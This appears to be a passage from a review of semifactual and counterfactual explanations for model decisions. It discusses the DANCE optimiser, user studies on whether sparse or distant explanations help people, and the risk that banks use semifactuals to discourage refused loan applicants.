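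This count is hard for a gradient-based solver to use because, like DSER's sparsity term, it is flat between its jumps. Bobek and colleagues write that such a solver couldn't use it because it is non-convex, but gradient methods routinely train neural networks on non-convex losses. *GradCFA* is gradient-based and still includes a similar count in its loss.

DANCE uses the *Tree-structured Parzen Estimator*, a solver that learns from the candidates it has already tried. In outline, it repeats three steps:

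1. Sort the candidates by loss and separate the best ones from the rest.
2. Estimate how common each feature value is in each group.
3. Propose new candidates with values that are common among the best and rare among the rest.

A jump in the loss does little harm here because the solver only uses which candidates are better. It can also handle choices that depend on earlier ones, so a semifactual search could first choose whether to change a feature and then, only if so, by how much. The solver could then return a feature to exactly its original value, which downhill simplex almost never does.

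Bobek and colleagues compared DANCE with seven other counterfactual methods on 140 data sets. They scaled all the terms to similar ranges and weighted them equally. DANCE was significantly better than the others on sparsity and plausibility, but Wachter's method and DiCE produced more diverse explanations. Removing the plausibility term made the explanations sparser, because with the term in place, changing one feature often meant changing others that depend on it.

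They also used DANCE to suggest improvements to email marketing campaigns that a model had classed as poor. DANCE found a change that would alter the classification for 3,248 of 5,000 campaigns, or 65%. Of the counterfactuals they counted, 84% changed only one feature, most often the hour the email was sent.

These tests covered only counterfactuals, for which DANCE's sparser competitors also tended to stay closer to the input. A semifactual version would have to reward distance from the input rather than closeness, and measure it differently. DANCE uses cosine distance, which compares the proportions between feature values and ignores their overall size, so doubling every scaled feature would give a distance of zero. Euclidean distance would reflect the change, and the reward for it would stay finite because DANCE already keeps each feature within the range of the training data.

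## Do people find sparse and distant explanations more useful?

A better solver helps people only if explanations with a lower loss are more useful to them. The case for DSER's loss depends on the claims that fewer changes make an explanation easier to understand and that larger changes make it more convincing. Anyone who shows the result to an applicant also assumes that a convincing explanation is useful.

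### Are fewer changes easier to understand?

*If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 100 methods for generating counterfactuals. It found that researchers defended sparsity mainly by intuition, sometimes with a brief appeal to the limits of working memory. Few researchers specified a number of feature changes, and those who did gave numbers ranging from one or two to as many as 30. The user studies that had shown a benefit from counterfactuals couldn't show whether changing fewer features makes them more useful, because all their examples changed a single feature.

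Förster and colleagues at the University of Ulm ran the first direct tests in 2020. According to Keane and colleagues, people in those tests rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much better than those with one. This may not carry over to semifactuals, because a second change in a semifactual may only offset the first, whereas in a counterfactual it gives the applicant something else to act on.

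*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 206 people rated 30 counterfactuals. The best predictors of satisfaction were how realistic the suggested actions seemed and how much people trusted them to work. Other ratings being equal, an extra point on either six-point scale was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction, compared with only 0.08 for an extra point of complexity.

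Domnich and colleagues conclude that complexity appears to be independent of satisfaction, but their regression cannot show this. Participants rated complexity from −2 ("too simple") to 2 ("too complex"), with 0 as the ideal. A straight line fitted to such ratings can be nearly flat even if people dislike both extremes. The paper's charts suggest that participants did dislike both, since high satisfaction clustered near 0 and low satisfaction was more common at the ends. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) reports an average complexity rating of −0.26 for the same data, so people found the explanations slightly too simple, if anything.

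The kind of feature in an explanation matters as well as the number of features. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people answered questions about an AI system's decisions more accurately when the explanation concerned a categorical feature, such as gender, than when it concerned a continuous one, such as weight. DSER's sparsity term counts a change to either kind of feature as one change.

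### Are larger changes more convincing?

"Even if" thoughts change what people believe about causes. In *Semifactual "even if" thinking*, McCloy and Byrne (2002) asked 367 students to imagine being an Olympic runner with a sprained ankle. The runner chooses the older of two painkillers, suffers nausea and drowsiness, and misses a medal by a tenth of a second.

Some students then read that athletes who took the newer drug had the same side effects, others read that those athletes had none, and the rest read nothing about those athletes. Each student also completed a thought beginning "even if", one beginning "if only", or neither. They then rated from 1 to 9 how far the choice of drug had caused the defeat, how much they regretted the choice, and how bad they felt.

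| Condition | Causal role of the choice | Regret | Feeling bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed an "even if" thought | 4.82 | 5.29 | 6.68 |
| Completed an "if only" thought | 5.23 | 5.36 | 7.29 |
| Completed neither | 5.67 | 5.88 | 7.30 |
| Newer drug had the same side effects | 4.26 | 4.08 | 7.07 |
| Newer drug had no side effects | 6.23 | 6.78 | 7.06 |
| No information about the newer drug | 5.25 | 5.73 | 7.16 |

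Completing an "even if" thought lowered the causal rating by 0.85 points compared with completing neither. Learning that the other drug was just as bad lowered it by about a point compared with having no information. Being told about the other drug is closer to receiving a semifactual from a bank, because the students did not have to think of the alternative themselves.

The experiment shows that semifactuals can persuade, but it did not test the effect of distance. The runner chose between two drugs, and McCloy and Byrne did not vary how different the alternative was.

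Early work on stored cases suggests that a larger change can eventually become less convincing. According to Aryal and Keane's survey, Doyle and colleagues argued that cases close to the decision boundary were less persuasive because they were more likely to be outliers. Halfway through one user test, Doyle's team had to redefine how much each difference added to an explanation, because their original values did not match users' judgements. DSER's linear distance term does not account for this possible loss of persuasiveness at larger distances.

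Aryal and Keane compared larger and smaller changes more directly in 2026. They showed 15 people 32 loan scenarios, half acceptances and half refusals. Each scenario came with two semifactuals about the same feature, and participants chose the one that would be more useful to the customer. In one scenario, the bank has accepted Aisha's application, with repayments set at 1% of her income. In one semifactual, the bank would still have accepted her application with repayments at 4%, and in the other, at 2.5%. In another scenario, the bank has refused Esme, who has four existing loans. In one semifactual, it would still have refused her if she had two loans, and in the other, if she had three.

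Participants preferred the semifactuals that ISF classed as "good" over the "bad" ones by 69% to 31% for accepted loans and by 81% to 19% for refused loans. The study did not isolate the effect of distance, because the good semifactuals described larger changes and also had a steadier fall in the key feature's contribution to the decision. Their trend scores lay between −1 and −0.8, compared with −0.6 to −0.3 for the bad ones.

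Aryal and Keane suggest that people may sense that another factor supports the decision. A simpler explanation is that participants responded to the size of the change, which was the only difference they could read in pairs like Aisha's and Esme's. Pairs with different distances but equally steady trends would test this.

Participants also judged how useful the explanations were, which is different from how convincing they were. If the bank would accept repayments of 4% of Aisha's income, it would presumably accept 2.5% too. People may have chosen the larger figure simply because they learned more from it.

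### When is a semifactual useful?

In 2023, Kenny and Huang compared semifactuals with counterfactuals. They recruited 15 people in the United States and showed them three accepted loan applications and three refused ones. Each application came with a semifactual from S-GEN and a counterfactual from DiCE, and participants rated how useful each explanation was from 1 to 5.

For accepted loans, semifactuals averaged 3.60 and counterfactuals 2.33. For refused loans, the order reversed, with semifactuals averaging 2.6 and counterfactuals 4.53. Both differences were statistically significant. The gap was larger for refused loans, though Kenny and Huang included these mainly for balance and to check that participants were paying attention.

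The result for accepted loans depends partly on the alternative that people compared. A counterfactual for a successful applicant describes how the application could have failed, which few people would want to act on. S-GEN also searches for changes that benefit the applicant, so the ratings may reflect the benefit more than the distance.

The ratings for refused loans help to interpret the 81% preference for the larger change that Aryal and Keane found. Their participants had to choose one of two semifactuals, so this preference doesn't mean that they found the larger change useful. A refused applicant might have preferred a counterfactual to either.

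In a separate study with another 15 people and the same number of scenarios, Aryal and Keane tested whether it helps to name the feature that supports the decision. In one scenario, the bank has refused Cora's request for a $14,318 loan. The shorter explanation is that the bank would have refused even a request for $1,397. The longer one adds "because your Age is 57". Participants preferred explanations with the added reason by 69% to 31% for accepted loans and by 80% to 20% for refused ones.

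This suggests that people want more than the shortest possible explanation, although both versions change only one feature. It is weaker evidence that ISF identifies the right supporting feature. No version gave a different feature as the reason, so people may prefer any explanation that contains a "because". Cora also cannot act on the reason she is given.

The percentages are weaker evidence than they appear to be. Aryal and Keane report p-values below 0.0001 for this study, but a 69% preference could reach that level only if they counted each choice separately. With 15 people and 16 scenarios per outcome, that makes 240 choices, but one person's choices are not independent. If six people always chose the longer explanation and the other nine chose at random, the longer one would get about 70% of the choices. The result for accepted loans is therefore compatible with most participants having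 no preference.

### Does a preferred explanation improve understanding?

People can find an explanation useful without learning how the model works. Kenny and Huang acknowledge that they measured only perceived usefulness. Domnich and colleagues describe an earlier study in which counterfactuals raised satisfaction and trust but did not significantly improve people's predictions of the system's behaviour. In another study they describe, counterfactuals improved comprehension without reliably raising confidence or trust.

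Even where counterfactuals improve understanding, the gain can be small. In *Features of Explainability*, people who received counterfactuals answered 63.6% of questions correctly, compared with 59.0% for a control group.

Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic (2024), in *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, tested how well people understood a software agent after seeing semifactuals. The agent moves around a small grid, chops down obstacles and tries to shoot a dragon. Each of the 90 participants studied nine examples with semifactuals that explained why the agent had not chopped or shot, then predicted its next action in new situations without explanations.

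Participants who had seen semifactuals from S-GEN predicted 68.62% of actions correctly, compared with 75.00% for SGRL-Rewind and 77.58% for SGRL-Advance, two methods designed for reinforcement learning agents. The differences were not statistically significant. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether semifactuals helped at all.

The user study also gives no sign that distance aids understanding. The participants who saw SGRL-Advance's semifactuals made the most accurate predictions, but in the paper's separate computer tests on the same task, that method's semifactuals were the closest to the original situation. Their average distance was 4.92, against 6.67 for S-GEN and 8.37 for SGRL-Rewind. This comparison is only suggestive, because the methods also differed in other ways.

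None of these studies tested DSER's own explanations. Artelt and Hammer wrote in 2022 that it was unclear whether their formalisation always gives explanations useful to humans, and called for a user study.

### Persuading people to give up

A true statement can serve the "evil" use that Artelt and Hammer describe. The applicant whose $70,000 request would have failed even at $10,000 may conclude that the bank will never lend to them, unless they also learn that a poor credit score was the reason. Kenny and Huang also raise the concern that such explanations make a refused applicant's situation seem helpless.

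This is more worrying because the students in McCloy and Byrne's study who completed "even if" thoughts also felt less bad about losing. That may comfort people when nothing can be done, but an applicant who feels resigned may not appeal a bad decision. Rewarding distance adds to the problem, because a refusal sounds more final when even a larger change would not have reversed it.

A semifactual can also mislead people about how much a feature matters. The earlier customer who could have borrowed $65,000 but not $70,000 might conclude from the first figure alone that the amount hardly matters. The closer a semifactual is to the decision boundary, the less important the feature can seem, even though a small further change would alter the decision.

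Artelt and Hammer suggest adding a counterfactual. The applicant with the poor credit score would then learn that asking for less would not help, and also what score they would need. The semifactual would still show why the bank recommends improving the score instead of reducing the loan. Kenny and Huang's ratings support this reply, since people found counterfactuals much more useful after a refusal. But a bank that wants to discourage applicants has no reason to add a counterfactual voluntarily, so the suggestion works best as a rule that banks must follow.

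Another safeguard is to check that the explanation is robust. Aryal and Keane's survey lists this among the ethical requirements for a semifactual, along with not using a feature that merely stands in for another. Kenny and Huang give a practical reason: someone who learns that they could borrow three times as much may need six months to find a house and may get another credit card in the meantime, and the bank's answer should still hold. Robustness protects people who rely on a semifactual, but it doesn't stop a refused applicant from drawing too broad a conclusion. A refusal that holds under many small variations may be even more discouraging.

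Kenny and Huang avoid the problem by using semifactuals only after good news, when people have no refusal to accept. This removes the main danger, but qualifying for a larger or longer loan doesn't mean a person should take one. In one of Aryal and Keane's scenarios, Kate learns that she could have repaid her $2,063 loan over 55 months instead of six, but she may still be better off with six.

Artelt and Hammer offer the most direct defence of giving semifactuals after a refusal, which is that these explanations show where effort would be wasted. An applicant about to spend a year trying to raise their income would want to know that doing so would not be enough.

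However, a change that fails alone may succeed in combination with another. In the earlier loan example, the bank approves if the rises in income and credit score add up to more than one standard deviation. Raising only one of them by 0.9 would not be enough. A method that produces several sparse explanations about different features could present both of these true semifactuals side by side. The applicant might reasonably give up on both changes, although making them together would secure the loan. A counterfactual that raises each feature by 0.6 would correct that impression.
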